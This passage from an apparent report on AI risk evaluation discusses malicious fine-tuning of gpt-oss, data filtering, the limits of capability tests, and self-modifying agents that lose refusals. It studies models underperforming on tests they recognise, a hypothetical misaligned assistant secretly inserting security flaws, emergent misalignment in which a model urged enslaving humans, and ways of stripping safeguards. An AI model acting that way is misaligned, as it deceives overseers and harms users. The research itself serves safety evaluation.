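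An attacker could also let the model keep trying. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when looking for flaws in public code on a private computer, but hundreds of failed attacks on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

### Whether the model is dangerous, and whether it adds danger

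OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the original model. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, also titled *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, no longer mentions the decision and describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

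OpenAI used an absolute standard and a relative one. The absolute standard is the High threshold, which a model meets in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. None of the tests measures this directly, so the argument relies partly on the relative standard, a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so gpt-oss should be below High too.

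This reasoning depends on OpenAI having been right about o3. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. It notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, the exception being ProtocolQA, which covers mistakes in published procedures. Whether a model counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on one test. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests but can't check how far either model was from the threshold.

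The review improved the test. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including more training on faulty laboratory procedures and a correction to ProtocolQA, which had overestimated models' performance. But METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The relative standard is marginal risk, or how much danger a release adds to what is already available. The argument for it is that withholding a model protects nobody from a capability that attackers can already download elsewhere. For a fair comparison, both models need the same modification budget, *B*:

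marginal capability = *C\**(*B*) for the new model − *C\**(*B*) for the best existing open model.

Wallace and colleagues applied malicious fine-tuning to their own model, gpt-oss, but not to the other open models they tested. They therefore probably underestimated what those models could be modified to do, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. This makes their conclusion that gpt-oss added little more credible. But they may also have missed better ways to modify gpt-oss, in which case they underestimated its worst-case capabilities too.

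The result also depends on what other developers have released. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI cites their results as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. A model that fails this standard can therefore pass it a month later without having become any safer.

A larger problem is that small increases add up. Suppose a model becomes unacceptably dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the best open model scores 50. Five developers then release models in turn, each two points better than the last. None of them adds much risk by this standard, but the fifth scores 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

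Test scores can miss other differences too. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A small group that can't afford to run a larger model might gain a lot from gpt-oss-120b even if the two models score the same. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out ease of use and fine-tuning.

### What attackers may have later

Wallace and colleagues list several ways someone might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try training the model on the documents about dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

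With more time, OpenAI could have tried all of these, but it couldn't have tested methods that didn't exist yet. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model's weights, for example, came a year after gpt-oss was released. Nobody knows whether a similar method would work on a larger model or for a dangerous skill. But people who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 still have it, and they can use any method that researchers discover later.

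OpenAI's test was arguably still a demanding one. It used the company's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and gpt-oss had already had so much training that easy improvements were probably scarce. Better methods will also work on newer models, so a future attacker may have no reason to choose gpt-oss. This is a good argument about marginal risk but a weaker one about absolute risk, because a dangerous version of gpt-oss would be just as dangerous if attackers had other models to choose from.

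Modifications can also build on each other. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, so METR did not assess it. An attacker could start from the start-up's model without paying for the retraining, so a test with a budget of several million dollars could underestimate what someone with a few thousand can achieve.

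The result therefore shows only that OpenAI did not get gpt-oss to High capability with a budget of this size and the methods it had in August 2025. If the company repeated the test as methods improve, it would at least learn how much room for error to allow in its next release.

### Keeping a capability out of reach

Developers can also try to make dangerous modifications harder, for example by removing the relevant material from the training data so that fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data.

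The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents. A gentler version used a small model to decide whether to keep some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did little better than chance when they had to judge each answer to the biology questions separately, and their performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop.

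The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, the method behind the tougher password locks. Che and colleagues had reversed unlearning in at most 16 steps. The contrast fits the idea that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

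Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lot for this field, but it is inexpensive. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least 10,000 times as much. Larger models would cost more to fine-tune. An attacker would also have to find suitable text, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

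Filtering also can't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a particular scientific abstract. When they supplied the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

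O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help. That is less reassuring if the hard part is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices, and that models that know the subject may also search more effectively than models that don't. They know of no study that has tested this directly in large models.

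How the data is filtered matters. OpenAI also filtered harmful material from the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They found no clear difference between the two in biology, perhaps because half of a large collection is enough for a model to learn the subject.

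Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. Cybersecurity is especially difficult to filter, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful for defence. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They found no convincing benefit, and the false information often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

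Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts a defence as successful if it stops an attacker from getting a model that both complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. For example, the model might lose its fluency as soon as someone trains it to cause harm. The Tamper Attack Resistance model that Che and colleagues tested had lost its fluency before anyone attacked it, which made it useless to honest users as well.

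How well a defence appears to work also depends on who tests it. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their own defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The inventors of a defence choose which attacks to try, and another team may find one they didn't think of.

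*Gradient Immunity* (2026) shows how much a claim of resistance can depend on which attacks it excludes. The paper considers models in which the developer protects a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for instance with encryption, and leaves the rest open to fine-tuning. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. It adds that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead. But replacing a small part of a model may cost far less than building a new one, and developers should worry about attackers who can afford only the former.

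### Which developers publish worst-case tests

Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Some developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

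The survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't show which developers have published comparable tests for models released in 2026. Some developers are working on the problem. Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose GLM-4.5 was one of the ten families in the survey. They recommend stricter triggers for open models in pre-release capability tests, because the developer can't add effective safeguards later. Nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, they note, so a developer that runs a worst-case test has to decide for itself what counts as passing.

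## What a failed attempt at elicitation proves

OpenAI tried to raise gpt-oss to High capability, failed, and took the failure as evidence that attackers would fail too. Reasoning of this kind is known as an inability argument. It has three premises:

- The test tasks are no harder than the harmful task.
- The evaluators came close to the best performance anyone could now get from the system.
- Nobody will do much better later, at least until the next test.

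If all three are true and the system still fails, it cannot do the harm. If any is false, someone else may succeed where the evaluators failed.

### From a test task to a harm

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a way of finding an upper bound, a number that a system's score on some measure of harm will not exceed in a particular use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides the work into four steps. For Clerk, they might look like this:

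1. Choose a risk metric, such as the number of fraudulent payments a month that Clerk could get past a customer's checks.
2. Build a proxy task that is safe to run, such as making practice payments at an invented company with the same checks.
3. Elicit the best performance Clerk can give on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that result to real customers.

The proxy task is often an easier part of the harmful one. Failing that part is good evidence that a system can't cause the harm only if every way of causing it requires that part. If Clerk can't forge a supplier's letterhead, that won't stop a fraudster who only needs to change an account number. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that proxy tasks may be too narrow, and that real settings may allow approaches nobody tested.

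A proxy can also be easier than real work in some ways and harder in others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its software tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, so failure on a clean one is fairly strong evidence that an agent would fail at similar real work. But METR limits the time and tokens for each run, and a patient attacker might allow more of both.

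Redwood Research suggests comparing the evaluators who do the elicitation with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the entire group of lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model. Such a team could still miss much of what the model can do, for mundane reasons. If it trains the model on human demonstrations, the model may learn to work as humans do when a different approach would suit it better. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. The team may also have the budget for only a few demonstrations, or fail to recognise an answer that is better than its own. A system may also underperform when it recognises a test, which weakens the claim that the evaluators came close to its best performance.

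No team can try every method that machine learning researchers will eventually develop. Redwood Research therefore recommends treating a long deployment as a series of short ones and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the system stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result, so it doesn't work for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

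### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If one modification within budget *B* scores 40%, then *C\**(*B*), the best score achievable within that budget, is at least 40%, however many others score lower. To prove that *C\**(*B*) is below 50%, an evaluator would have to show that no modification within the budget reaches 50%, and she can try only a few of them.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write data outside its allotted memory. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt each and all of them with several. The original 5% was a valid lower bound on the model's ability, but it was too low by a factor of 20 as an upper bound.

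A failed attempt is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the evaluators were to succeed if the capability was there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that Clerk has some hidden skill, and her methods would find it 90% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

If the methods would find the skill only 40% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the chance that the model has it only to 13%. Experiments on locked models give evaluators some idea of how often their methods work.

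### When the tasks run out

A system can also do so well that a test no longer measures its limit, which is called a ceiling effect. METR saw this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. METR can locate that length well only if it has plenty of shorter tasks and plenty of longer ones that the model often fails.

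METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's estimated time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Anthropic couldn't have used this test to support a claim that the horizon was below 40 hours, because much higher values also fit the data.

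Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks had run out only at a 50% success threshold. If METR required 80% or 95%, there would still be plenty of room for improvement. This is a fair point about reliability, which matters to a company that wants to hand over a job without checking the result. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who can recognise a success can try again. At a success rate of 50%, three independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

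The opposite problem is a floor effect. In OpenAI's simulated network attack, for example, every model scored 0% without hints. A model that is far from succeeding and one that is a single step away can both score zero, so evaluators need some tasks of intermediate difficulty to tell them apart.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models clearly have room to improve on this task, but the result is a failed attempt at elicitation, and somebody else's prompts or scaffold might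 produce a useful design.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get Clerk to send a fraudulent payment, and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes in *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. If *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce no successes less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

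The 95% limit is approximately 3/*N*. Testers need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower it to 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million.

A rate below 1% may still be too high. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that Clerk makes no fraudulent payments in 300 attempts. A fraudster who then makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation is also valid only if the attempts are independent. METR usually runs a model six times on each task, so 50 tasks would give 300 runs. But repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If all six runs of each task always ended the same way, the 300 runs would contain only 50 independent results, and the limit would rise from 1% to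 about 6%.

Even with independent attempts, the limit applies only to the system and distribution of inputs that were tested. Adding a tool or fine-tuning the model creates a system with a different *p*. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one invoice layout in every 1,000 fools Clerk every time. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing that layout, but a fraudster who discovers it will use it for every invoice.

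Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much the conclusion drawn from passed tests can depend on an assumed failure rate. They imagine a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer doesn't want. They assume that a misaligned assistant inserts a security flaw in 1% of tasks, independently each time, and that an aligned one never does. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned drops below 1 in 20,000. But if the assumed rate is 0.1%, the chance is still 27% after the same 1,000 tests, and a misaligned assistant would insert about ten flaws in its next 10,000 tasks. Kovařík and colleagues call the first argument naive, partly because it assumes a fixed rate.

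### Claiming less

In a paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a system can do. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance, and more training or a new scaffold might turn failure into success. A system that has only part of a skill may also pick up the missing pieces from material in its prompt.

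A developer can respond by making a narrower claim. Ledger, Clerk's rival, reached 33% on the difficult fraud tasks after $10,000 of work. If its developer considers the risk acceptable up to 50%, it might claim that no customer who spends up to $10,000 can push Ledger above 50% on these tasks before next March. If the evaluators could fine-tune Ledger and customers can only send it prompts, the evaluators had stronger access than any customer. The 17-point gap also leaves a safety margin in case somebody does better. The claim does not cover a state with $10 million to spend, and Ledger reached 95% at that budget.

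Stronger access to a model helps testers recover capabilities. In the experiments on unlearned biology, fine-tuning almost always recovered at least as much as the best input attack.

Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations could in principle assess how an existing system might be misused, provided the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They doubt that current evaluators are. Evaluators also lose the advantage of special access if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who think that determined states could already do so. Outsiders can't easily judge what a state's own specialists could get from a model, because that information is classified.

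The narrower claim therefore seems sound for ordinary customers of a well-protected closed model, if the tests resemble what those customers could do. It is much weaker for states. It also doesn't cover a system that acts on its own and uses an ability no human evaluator found. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who study misuse need to consider only what people can elicit, but a system acting on its own might do more.

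Evaluators can help readers by stating what they tried and what they claim. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported having access for 10 business days and using five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and said it had not set out to check whether Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds.

### How much margin to leave

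A safety margin has to cover two things: whatever the evaluators missed, and whatever improves before they test again. Suppose a developer believes that a system becomes dangerous when its time horizon on some kind of task reaches *H* hours. Evaluators measure a horizon of *h* hours and think that better elicitation might multiply it by a factor of *e*. If horizons double every *T* months and the developer needs *r* months to test again and add safeguards, the next test should start within

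*T* × log₂(*H* / (*h* × *e*)) − *r* months.

Suppose *H* is 64 hours, *h* is 8 hours, *e* is 2 and *r* is 2 months. Better elicitation might already bring the horizon to 16 hours. It would then have to double twice more to reach 64 hours.

| Time for horizons to double | Time until the system could be dangerous | Latest start for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 6 months from now |
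| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months from now |
| 1 month | 2 months | Now |

A doubling time of four months is realistic, since Newsroom America gives it as the trend in METR's original plot. When progress becomes twice as fast, the wait before the next test shrinks by two-thirds rather than half, because the developer still needs two months to respond.

Progress may already have sped up this much at one company. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. Researchers estimate that greater use of AI in research and development could explain about 80% of the acceleration. If so, better models may shorten the margin again. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic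 in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The factor *e* is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. A factor of 2 would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% in CyberSecEval 2. Developers can also express the margin in training compute, for example by testing again each time they quadruple it. But a verifier, a better scaffold or a new training method can use up that margin with little or no extra training compute.

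Many developers hope to get early warning from precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor and the dangerous capability might appear closer together than expected, or even at the same time. For example, a new scaffold might improve both at once.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then begin to improve. Researchers call this emergence. It makes forecasting hard, because chance-level scores don't show when improvement will start.

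Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning of what stronger models will be able to do. When they fine-tuned models on a task, performance began to improve in weaker models than it did with prompting alone, and more training examples moved that point to weaker models still. They could therefore fine-tune today's models on different amounts of data, see where the improvement began each time, and estimate where it would begin with only a few examples in a prompt.

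They measured a model's strength by its loss, *L*, when predicting ordinary text, where a lower loss means a stronger model. They described accuracy on a task as

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Here *B* is the accuracy before any improvement, *E* is the loss at which improvement begins, and *A* is how steeply accuracy rises after that. With *D* fine-tuning examples, they found that *E* roughly follows

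*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)*ᵅ* + *C*.

They estimated *k*, *α* and *C* from the fine-tuned models, then got the forecast by setting *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to versions saved during the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, then compared the forecast with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true starting point. (A nat is a unit of loss, equal to about 1.44 bits.) They then left out the stronger versions to see how far ahead the method would still work.

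| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training computing power |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 1.9 times |

If a developer quadruples its training computing power every year, a forecast across a 4.3-fold increase in that power would give about a year's warning, and one across a 1.9-fold increase would give less than six months. The researchers note that OpenAI has forecast across a 1,000-fold increase, but only for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

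Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of its problems. The method predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because doing so would take a much larger model trained on the same kind of data. Their four successful forecasts were for tasks where the results of larger models were already known.

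This qualifies Barnett and Thiergart's view that evaluations can't reliably forecast what future systems will do, but doesn't overturn it. The models all had much the same design and differed mainly in size and amount of training data. The method may not transfer to models trained in other ways, or to agents that have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out skills the weaker models already have or speeds up a change that would otherwise come with scale.

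The forecast applies to models that people only prompt. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and with fine-tuning the improvement appears earlier, in weaker models. A developer planning an open release should therefore use the fine-tuned results as its warning.

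## What happens to safety when agents modify themselves

People who download an open-weight model choose how to change it, but a self-modifying agent changes itself as it works, often with nobody reviewing the result. Clerk made a small change of this kind when it wrote its note about mismatched bank accounts.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent by the four parts that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the steps it follows and how it combines their results. After each task, an update rule *f* takes the current parts (*θ*), the record of what the agent did (*τ*) and the feedback it received (*r*), and produces the parts for the next task:

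*θ′* = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*).

Developers usually design *f* to make the agent better at its tasks. An update can therefore weaken a safeguard without lowering the agent's score if no task depends on that safeguard. Shao and colleagues call the harmful outcomes "misevolution" and tested each of the four parts separately.

### Training on its own tasks

In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. A program checks the answers, so the model needs no examples from people. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two coding models refused nearly a third of requests for malicious code before the training, but only 0.6% and 5% afterwards.

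The invented tasks contained nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning was the cause, the researchers fine-tuned one of the programming models on the correctly solved tasks, using ordinary supervised learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that training on a harmless skill can be enough to weaken safety training.

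SEAgent operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard and trains its own model. It looks at its recent failures and sets itself progressively harder tasks. Shao and colleagues tested it on RiOSWorld, a set of risky situations for computer-use agents, and compared it with UI-TARS-7B-DPO, the model it started from. The unsafe completion rate, how often the agent carried out the unsafe action, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. In tests involving reCAPTCHA puzzles, however, it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

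To complete an unsafe action, an agent has to be both willing and able. SEAgent had become much more able. Its success rate on ordinary word-processor tasks had risen from 4.4% to 31.8%, so some of the new unsafe completions may be actions the earlier agent would have tried and failed to complete. But it had also become more willing in most categories, according to a separate measure of how often it intended the unsafe action. The original agent had refused plainly harmful instructions, while the retrained one began carrying out a request to put a horrific picture in a normal video to frighten people on social media.

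### Learning from memory

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. SE-Agent (a different system with a similar name) fixes software bugs and writes down strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds of bug fixing, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the stored strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt.

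The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor gave an answer that counted as a successful attack. An evaluator who looked only at refusals would have overestimated the increase in harm more than twofold. The damage was also easy to undo, since removing the strategies from the prompt would restore the original agent.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including how satisfied each customer had been. They then gave the agent a new request. None of the seven models they tested did anything unsafe without a history. In one of three runs with the histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in 39 of 40 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 14. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told someone who had been shot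 to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned high ratings in past cases.

The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the results show that memory can have this effect but not how often it would in practice. They also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it with ten requests after every ten conversations. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Clerk made a similar mistake when it turned one supplier's change of bank into a rule about every supplier.

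### Tools and workflows

Some agents write small programs and save them to reuse later. Shao and colleagues made 25 pairs of tasks to test how safe this is. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive. The second could exploit a flaw in the saved program, for instance with an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agent did something unsafe in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. This figure alone doesn't show that reusing programs made the agents less safe, because an agent that wrote a new program every time might make the same mistakes.

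Agents can also pick up tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious model, refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused one. The instructions had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which probably made them less likely to notice the malicious code. When the researchers asked for a safety check first, Qwen3-235B refused 69%.

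The test of workflows used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. The search started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds on programming problems, the best workflow had the model write three answers, and a further step chose between them. The agent refused 36.3% of malicious requests before the search and 5.6% after it.

Much of that drop may be arithmetic, because a step that selects the best of three attempts will usually pass over a refusal if there is an alternative. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request tend to end the same way, though, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step also favoured more detailed answers, which in this test could mean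 more complete malware.

### Lost refusals and gained skill

The table compares three of these changes with the agents' progress on ordinary work and with what happened when the researchers tried to repair the damage.

| What changed | Safety measure | Before | After | After attempted repair | Ordinary skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter base model) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Mathematics: 64.8% to 74.4% |
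| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Bug fixing: 46% to 60% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | Programming: 81.6% to 93.3% |

The researchers tried simple repairs. For the weights, they trained the model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions. For the workflow, they instructed the step that selects a solution to avoid harmful ones. Each repair made the agent safer, but none restored its original level of safety. The memory repair didn't affect the agent's ability to fix bugs.

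We can estimate how much of the extra harm came from fewer refusals by using Harding and Sharadin's idea of success when a model tries. Before AFlow's changes, the agent refused 36.3% of malicious requests and succeeded at 54.4%, so it succeeded in 54.4/63.7 = 85% of the cases it didn't refuse. Afterwards it refused 5.6% and succeeded at 83.1%, which is 83.1/94.4 = 88% of the cases it didn't refuse. If that rate had stayed at 85%, the overall success rate would still have risen by about 26 points instead of 29. The agent had become far less likely to refuse but only slightly better at writing malware, assuming the requests it used to refuse were about as hard as the others.

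The difference between losing refusals and gaining skill matters because the two changes affect different people. People who hold the weights can already remove refusals, so the loss hardly changes *C\**(*B*), the best score they can reach within their budget. The loss matters much more where customers can only send prompts, or where a company relies on the agent to stop when something looks wrong. A gain in skill can raise the best achievable score for everyone.

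### Why a narrow change can spread

In the best-known example of a narrow change with broad effects, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment.

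In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same sort of code, but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The broad change didn't appear, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the original examples fit both "write flawed code" and "act against the person you are helping" equally well. The same weights produce code, advice and opinions, so if training strengthens the second lesson, it will affect all of them.

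That explanation doesn't easily apply to Absolute-Zero, whose practice tasks gave no hint of bad intent. Shao and colleagues suggest instead that safety training is shallow, in that developers add it late and further training for another purpose can overwrite it. The outcomes also differ. The Absolute-Zero models became more willing to do harmful things on request, whereas Betley's model did them without being asked.

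Other narrow improvements have had side effects. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training a model to be more helpful made it worse at keeping private information in its proper context. In other work it cites, adjusting a model's internal activity for an apparently unrelated purpose made the model easier to talk into breaking its rules.

A written rule can spread in a similar way. Das and colleagues describe an assistant that changed its standing instructions in response to feedback on one task. The new instruction was useful for that task, but in a later one it led the assistant to give somebody access details they didn't need. A copy that had never changed its instructions left the details out. A person could read the new instruction to see what had gone wrong, unlike a change to the weights.

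### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built a system that works on its own software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the second half of its name from an older theoretical design, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests its changes instead. It begins with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

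1. Propose: an agent reads the logs from its own test and suggests a new feature for itself.
2. Test: it writes the feature into a copy of its code, and the system tries the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
3. Archive: the system keeps every new agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.
4. Branch: it picks the next parent from the whole archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.

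The DGM changes the scaffold but not the model's weights. For example, it might add a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or make several attempts and choose the best. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

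Those scores are dated, since the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, but how the DGM reached them is still instructive. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only the current leader would have discarded them. The gain was also larger with a better model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

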